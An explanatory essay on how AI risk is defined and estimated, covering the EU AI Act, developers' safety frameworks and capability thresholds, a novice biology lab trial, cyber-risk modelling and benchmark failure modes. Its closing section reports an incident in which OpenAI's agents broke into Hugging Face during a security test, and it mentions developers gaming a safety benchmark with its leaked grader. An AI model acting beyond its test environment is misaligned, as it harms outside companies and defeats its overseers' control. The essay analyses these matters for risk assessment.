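The EU's AI Act bans some AI systems, sets requirements for others and leaves the rest largely alone, depending on how much risk they pose. According to *Article 3*, a page in the European Commission's online guide to the Act, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A failure mode alone is therefore not a risk under the Act, and neither is a harm described without considering its probability.

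The definition still leaves a lot open. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, point out that the Commission has presented no specific method for calculating risk, and that "probability", "severity" and "combination" can each mean several things. The probability, for example, depends on which event is chosen. If the refund agent overpays in one conversation in 10,000 and handles 2,000 conversations a day, the probability of at least one overpayment is 0.01% in a given conversation but practically 100% over a year. Gasiola and colleagues see the same ambiguity in social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly but the effects add up.

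The choice of event matters because companies often assess their own systems. The Act lists high-risk uses, such as helping judges to interpret the law, but a company can avoid the high-risk label if it judges that its system poses no significant risk. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation gives the lowest risk estimate. If a company assigns a probability of zero to any harm it has never recorded, keeping fewer records will make its system look safer.

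That company would be making the common error of taking a low estimate as proof that a way of failing doesn't exist. Gasiola and colleagues attribute the zero to a "frequentist" view of probability. This is a little unfair, because the rule of three is also frequentist, and under it the failure rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 tests without a failure. They also mention the cautious alternative of using the upper end of the plausible range. A regulator who required this would remove the incentive to keep few records, since less data means a higher upper bound.

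Severity is also difficult to measure, because the Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, and many of these rights have no natural unit. An EU court ordered the Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred, but damage to democracy has no comparable price. Gasiola and colleagues suggest ranking violations by how seriously they interfere with a right. This is sensible, but it has the same problem as risk priority numbers, because multiplying a rank by a probability doesn't give a meaningful quantity.

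The EU AI Act defines risk as a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm. On one reading, the Act puts severity first instead of simply multiplying the two, so a regulator considers probability only for systems that could do serious harm. For example, the Act bans the police from using live biometric identification in public places, with some exceptions, however improbable harm may be in a particular case. Probability enters later, when a company argues that its own version of a high-risk use is harmless. The order affects the outcome because a regulator who starts with severity may never examine a small harm that reaches millions of people, while one who starts with probability may overlook a rare catastrophe.

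The Act's rules also depend on a system's purpose. The Act bans software that infers workers' emotions but allows it for medical or security purposes, even though the intrusion may be just as serious. A system's legal category doesn't measure how likely or severe its harms are, because legislators have already weighed those harms against its benefits.

The EU has a separate code of practice for general-purpose models, the kind on which companies build products like the refund agent. It concerns models that pose "systemic risks", and developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that signatories must give the EU's AI Office a document, usually called a safety framework, that meets specified criteria for risk management. Touzet and colleagues add that the code explicitly asks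 signatories to model systemic risks. They define risk modelling as setting out the steps from a source of harm to the harm itself, and then estimating its likelihood and severity. A list of failure modes would help signatories begin to set out those steps, but it wouldn't help them estimate likelihood or severity.

### Capability thresholds

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that most developers' frameworks rely on capability thresholds. A developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model reaches the threshold. According to Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), analysts set a threshold after working out who could use a capability to do harm and how, then design tests that show when a model is getting close to it.

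Touzet and colleagues object that a capability is a source of risk, not a risk. In Kaplan and Garrick's example, it corresponds to the ocean and not to the chance of drowning. A test score is one input to a risk model, and it leaves out who might attack, what they would attack and how the attack would lead to harm. A formula from Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, makes the gap visible:

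P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse | capability exists) × P(harm | misuse)

Suppose tests prove that a model can find flaws in payment software, so the first factor is 1. If the developer offers the model only to customers it has checked, the other two factors might be 20% and 10%, and the probability of the harmful scenario is 2%. If anyone can download the model, those two factors might be 90% and 30%, and the probability is 27%. In this invented example, the probability changes even though the model's test score stays the same. *CENTRY* (2026), a proposal for continually updated risk estimates, similarly concludes that a model's risk can change with the conditions of deployment.

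The formula also leaves out severity, which Wisakanto and colleagues rate separately on six levels, from marginal to globally catastrophic. They use broad bands for likelihood too, because they think precise probabilities are unjustified for events with little or no history.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls capabilities an "imperfect proxy for risk" but defends capability thresholds because capabilities are easier to evaluate than risk. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) notes that a large study of whether a model helps people do harm can take months, while new versions appear from week to week. It proposes using past studies to predict a new model's effect from its benchmark scores. Researchers would then run new human trials only as spot checks or when the prediction exceeds a set threshold.

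Another argument for capability tests is that they can be very informative when a model fails them. If the model lacks a capability that an attack requires, the first factor in the formula is zero and the other two no longer matter. A developer can then release the model without estimating how many criminals want to use it for that attack. But this works only if the testers tried hard enough to bring the capability out, a condition that Google DeepMind attaches to its own tests. Otherwise the developer is again treating a failure to find something as proof that it isn't there.

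Passing a test is less informative. A pass may be a good reason to add safeguards, but Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* that a developer who never measures the risk can't tell how much the safeguards reduce it.

Thresholds are also hard to compare. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, examined what three developers' frameworks said about cyberattacks:

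| Framework | What triggers stronger safeguards | What the threshold concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High level | The model removes bottlenecks that limit large-scale cyber operations | Capability |
| OpenAI, Critical level | The model can attack well-protected systems by itself, in ways OpenAI specifies | Capability |
| Google DeepMind | The model helps enough with serious attacks to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale" | Outcome |
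| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No cyber threshold | None |

A model could reach OpenAI's High level without reaching Google DeepMind's threshold. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a definition of risk, since expected harm combines likelihood and severity. But the wording doesn't specify how much harm is "severe", so an outsider would struggle to check whether a model had reached the threshold.

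### A laboratory trial with novices

In biology, a model's test scores can differ greatly from its effect on what people do. Language models have outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

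The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that would normally block some of their answers. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
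| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The first row is based on only nine successes in total, so it is compatible with very different effects and doesn't prove that AI is no help to novices making viruses. The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate for people who use only the internet is 6.6%, the rate with models could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 17%.

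The other results give some reason to think the models helped. The difference in the cell culture task narrowly missed statistical significance, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added after the trial, the researchers combined the tasks and estimated that models raise the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold. The range around that estimate, from 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, which would mean no effect. Participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

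The trial is therefore good evidence against assuming that a model with expert-level scores turns beginners into experts. It is much weaker evidence that models don't help at all, and weaker still for models released since mid-2025. Even a precise result would cover only one step towards a risk estimate, because the trial wasn't designed to measure how many people would try to make a dangerous virus or how much harm they would do if they succeeded. Anterola and colleagues tried to express developers' biological thresholds as expected harm, and concluded that the evidence was too limited to give a number.

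### From benchmark scores to dollars

More data is available in cybersecurity, where attacks are common and some victims report their losses. Murray and colleagues used such data to estimate how much AI adds to the annual damage from cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, presents their six-step method as one of the two main approaches in a literature that is still small.

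They chose nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, and described each with four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. To estimate the chance of success, they divided the attack into steps and assumed that it fails if any step fails. Unlike in the usual failure analysis, the system that can fail here is the attack, so a failure prevents the damage.

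In the third step, the researchers estimated all four factors for a world in which attackers have no useful AI, based on past cases, official statistics and expert review. In the fourth, they chose two benchmarks to represent what AI can do, Cybench (40 security puzzles) and BountyBench (40 real software vulnerabilities). In the fifth, nine cybersecurity experts looked at one scenario and estimated how the factors would change if attackers had an AI that could solve tasks of a given difficulty. The experts discussed their answers and then estimated again. To cover more scenarios, the researchers also had language models play the part of experts.

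The last step was to combine the estimates. Each expert had given ranges, so a computer repeatedly drew a value for each factor from these ranges and calculated the resulting damage. The output is a spread of possible annual losses. An invented example with single values shows why the calculation can give surprising results:

| Factor | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 100 | 120 |
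| Attempts per group each year | 20 | 30 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 2% | 3% |
| Damage per success | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Expected damage a year | $2 million | $5.4 million |

No single factor rises by more than half, but expected damage is 2.7 times as high. An analyst who looked only at whether AI makes attacks more likely to succeed would miss much of the increase.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI systems available at the time than without AI. Murray and colleagues kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference, so the seven don't represent cyberattacks in general. They also assumed that attackers could use all of an AI system's dangerous capabilities, despite any safeguards. Neither benchmark tests the ability to deceive people, although one of the scenarios is phishing.

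The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The language models used in their place often produced estimates with less uncertainty and a lower total risk. Nobody knows which estimates were closer to the truth, but the lower uncertainty in the models' estimates is a reason for caution, since the models had no obvious source of better information.

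Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They publish them mainly so that experts can see where they disagree, which is also what made Carlsmith's six premises most useful. A critic who thinks the total is too high can dispute the number of attackers and suggest a better figure, which isn't possible with a statement that a model poses "significant cyber risk".

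Even the baseline damage figure is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues, who use a similar calculation to compare developers' thresholds, start with an estimate of $500 billion a year in worldwide cybercrime damage, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They treat the $16.6 billion in losses reported to the FBI in 2024 as a lower bound because many losses are never reported. If AI raised the damage by 1%, the increase would be $5 billion using the $500 billion estimate and $166 million using the FBI figure.

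They also multiply the expected harm from AI by a factor that depends on how the developer releases the model. Public access over the internet counts as 1, restricted access as less than 1, and a model anyone can download may count as more than 1. They chose all these values themselves, for illustration. Still, the method counts the release decision as part of the risk, unlike a capability score, which is the same however the model is released.

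### What the safety frameworks promise

A developer could calculate all this in private, so its published framework is an incomplete guide to its practices, but it does show what outsiders can hold the developer to. Stelling and colleagues, who work or worked at the non-profit SaferAI, rated the frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

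The median score was 16% for identifying risks, which includes risk modelling, and 17% for analysing and evaluating them. A company that matched the highest scorer on every criterion would have scored 47% for identification and 39% for analysis and evaluation. No company reached 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions. Most scored close to zero on commitments to look for risks they hadn't already thought of.

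The ratings should be treated with some caution because SaferAI based its criteria on a risk management framework that one of the raters, Siméon Campos, had helped to write. Murray and Touzet also worked at SaferAI when they made their case for risk modelling. Companies' low scores on the practices SaferAI recommends are therefore unsurprising, though the missing definitions of acceptable risk would be a gap by almost any standard. The scores also measure whether a commitment exists rather than how good it is, so a company with safe models may score low because its document is poorly written.

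Vague promises may also be safer for the company. A California law allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own framework. A court could in principle examine a promise to keep the yearly probability of a billion-dollar accident below 0.1%, but it would be much harder to prove that a company had broken a promise to keep risks "acceptable".

Some developers have begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Touzet and colleagues warn against treating them as a substitute for risk modelling. A safety case's writer must gather enough evidence for its conclusion, but needn't trace every route to harm. Touzet and colleagues cite Leveson's suggestion that safety cases would work better if their writers tried to show that the system was *unsafe*, which is much closer to how an engineer fills in an FMEA.

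### Failure modes of the tests themselves

Capability thresholds depend on benchmarks, which can also fail. In *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025) define a benchmark's failure mode as a way it could give people faulty information for a real decision. They examined 26 benchmarks and listed 57 failure modes and 196 measures to mitigate them. Their scoring system, BenchRisk, rates severity and likelihood separately on scales from 0 to 1, then multiplies the two.

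One failure mode is that developers can run a benchmark as often as they like, which lets them tune a model to it. McGregor and colleagues give this a severity of 0.8. Every failure mode starts with a likelihood of 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. If the benchmark's owners restrict access, the likelihood falls by 70% to 0.3 but the severity stays the same, so the risk falls to 0.3 × 0.8, or 0.24. The benchmark receives 0.56 points for this reduction. BenchRisk adds up these points and converts the total to a score from 0 to 100, where higher is better.

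Most of the 26 benchmarks scored lowest on longevity, which is how well they stay reliable over time, and only two scored above 30. Academic researchers usually publish their test questions so that others can repeat their work, but developers can then train models on them. A leaked test of dangerous skills may only lead to unnecessary safeguards, because it makes a model look more dangerous than it is, but a leaked safety test makes a model look safer than it is. McGregor and colleagues note that developers who obtained the program that grades answers in AILuminate, a safety benchmark, could use it to filter out every answer it would mark as unsafe and get a perfect score.

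AILuminate had the best average score, at 74, but at least one of BenchRisk's authors had also worked on AILuminate. The scoring also involves a good deal of judgement. When five of the authors separately checked another benchmark for the 196 measures, all five agreed on only 117.

BenchRisk is unusually clear about what it multiplies, but its likelihoods are based on judgment rather than measurement. Each starts at 1, a deliberate worst case, and experts estimated how much each measure lowers it. A score therefore shows how much protection experts think a benchmark's makers have added, rather than how often the benchmark misleads anyone. The method also multiplies the reductions together, so two measures that each halve the likelihood cut it to a quarter. As with the shop's safeguards, that is too optimistic if the same problem can defeat both.

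Without the scores, the list of 57 failure modes would not be a risk assessment, and neither is Microsoft's list of 27 for AI agents. A buyer who treated both lists as risk assessments might wrongly conclude from their lengths that benchmarks are twice as dangerous as agents. This error is the opposite of taking a low estimate as proof of safety.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a security test. This one incident is enough to establish a failure mode, in which agents working on a test attack a real company. Engineers don't need to know how often this happens to investigate why the agents went outside the test and how they were able to.

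The incident doesn't show how often such break-ins happen. To estimate that rate, OpenAI would have to count the comparable tests in which agents had the same opportunity, including those in which nothing happened. The estimate would still apply only to security tests with similar models and safeguards, not to an agent that answers customers. Citing the break-in as proof that AI agents are generally likely to attack companies would be making the catalogue error on the basis of a single incident.

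Severity needs a separate estimate, because the damage to Hugging Face is the outcome of only one scenario. The same behaviour might do no damage in a test environment with no route to the internet, but could endanger patients if the agents reached a hospital's computers. Analysts therefore need to consider several scenarios to estimate both the usual damage and the worst case.

OpenAI paused some of its training and tightened its controls without waiting for either estimate. That was reasonable, since the failure had already happened and another one could have hurt people outside the company. Deciding what to do after the repairs is harder, because even a long run of comparable tests without an attack wouldn't prove that the agents had lost the tendency. OpenAI would have to test the barriers around the agents separately, as the shop can do with its payment software.
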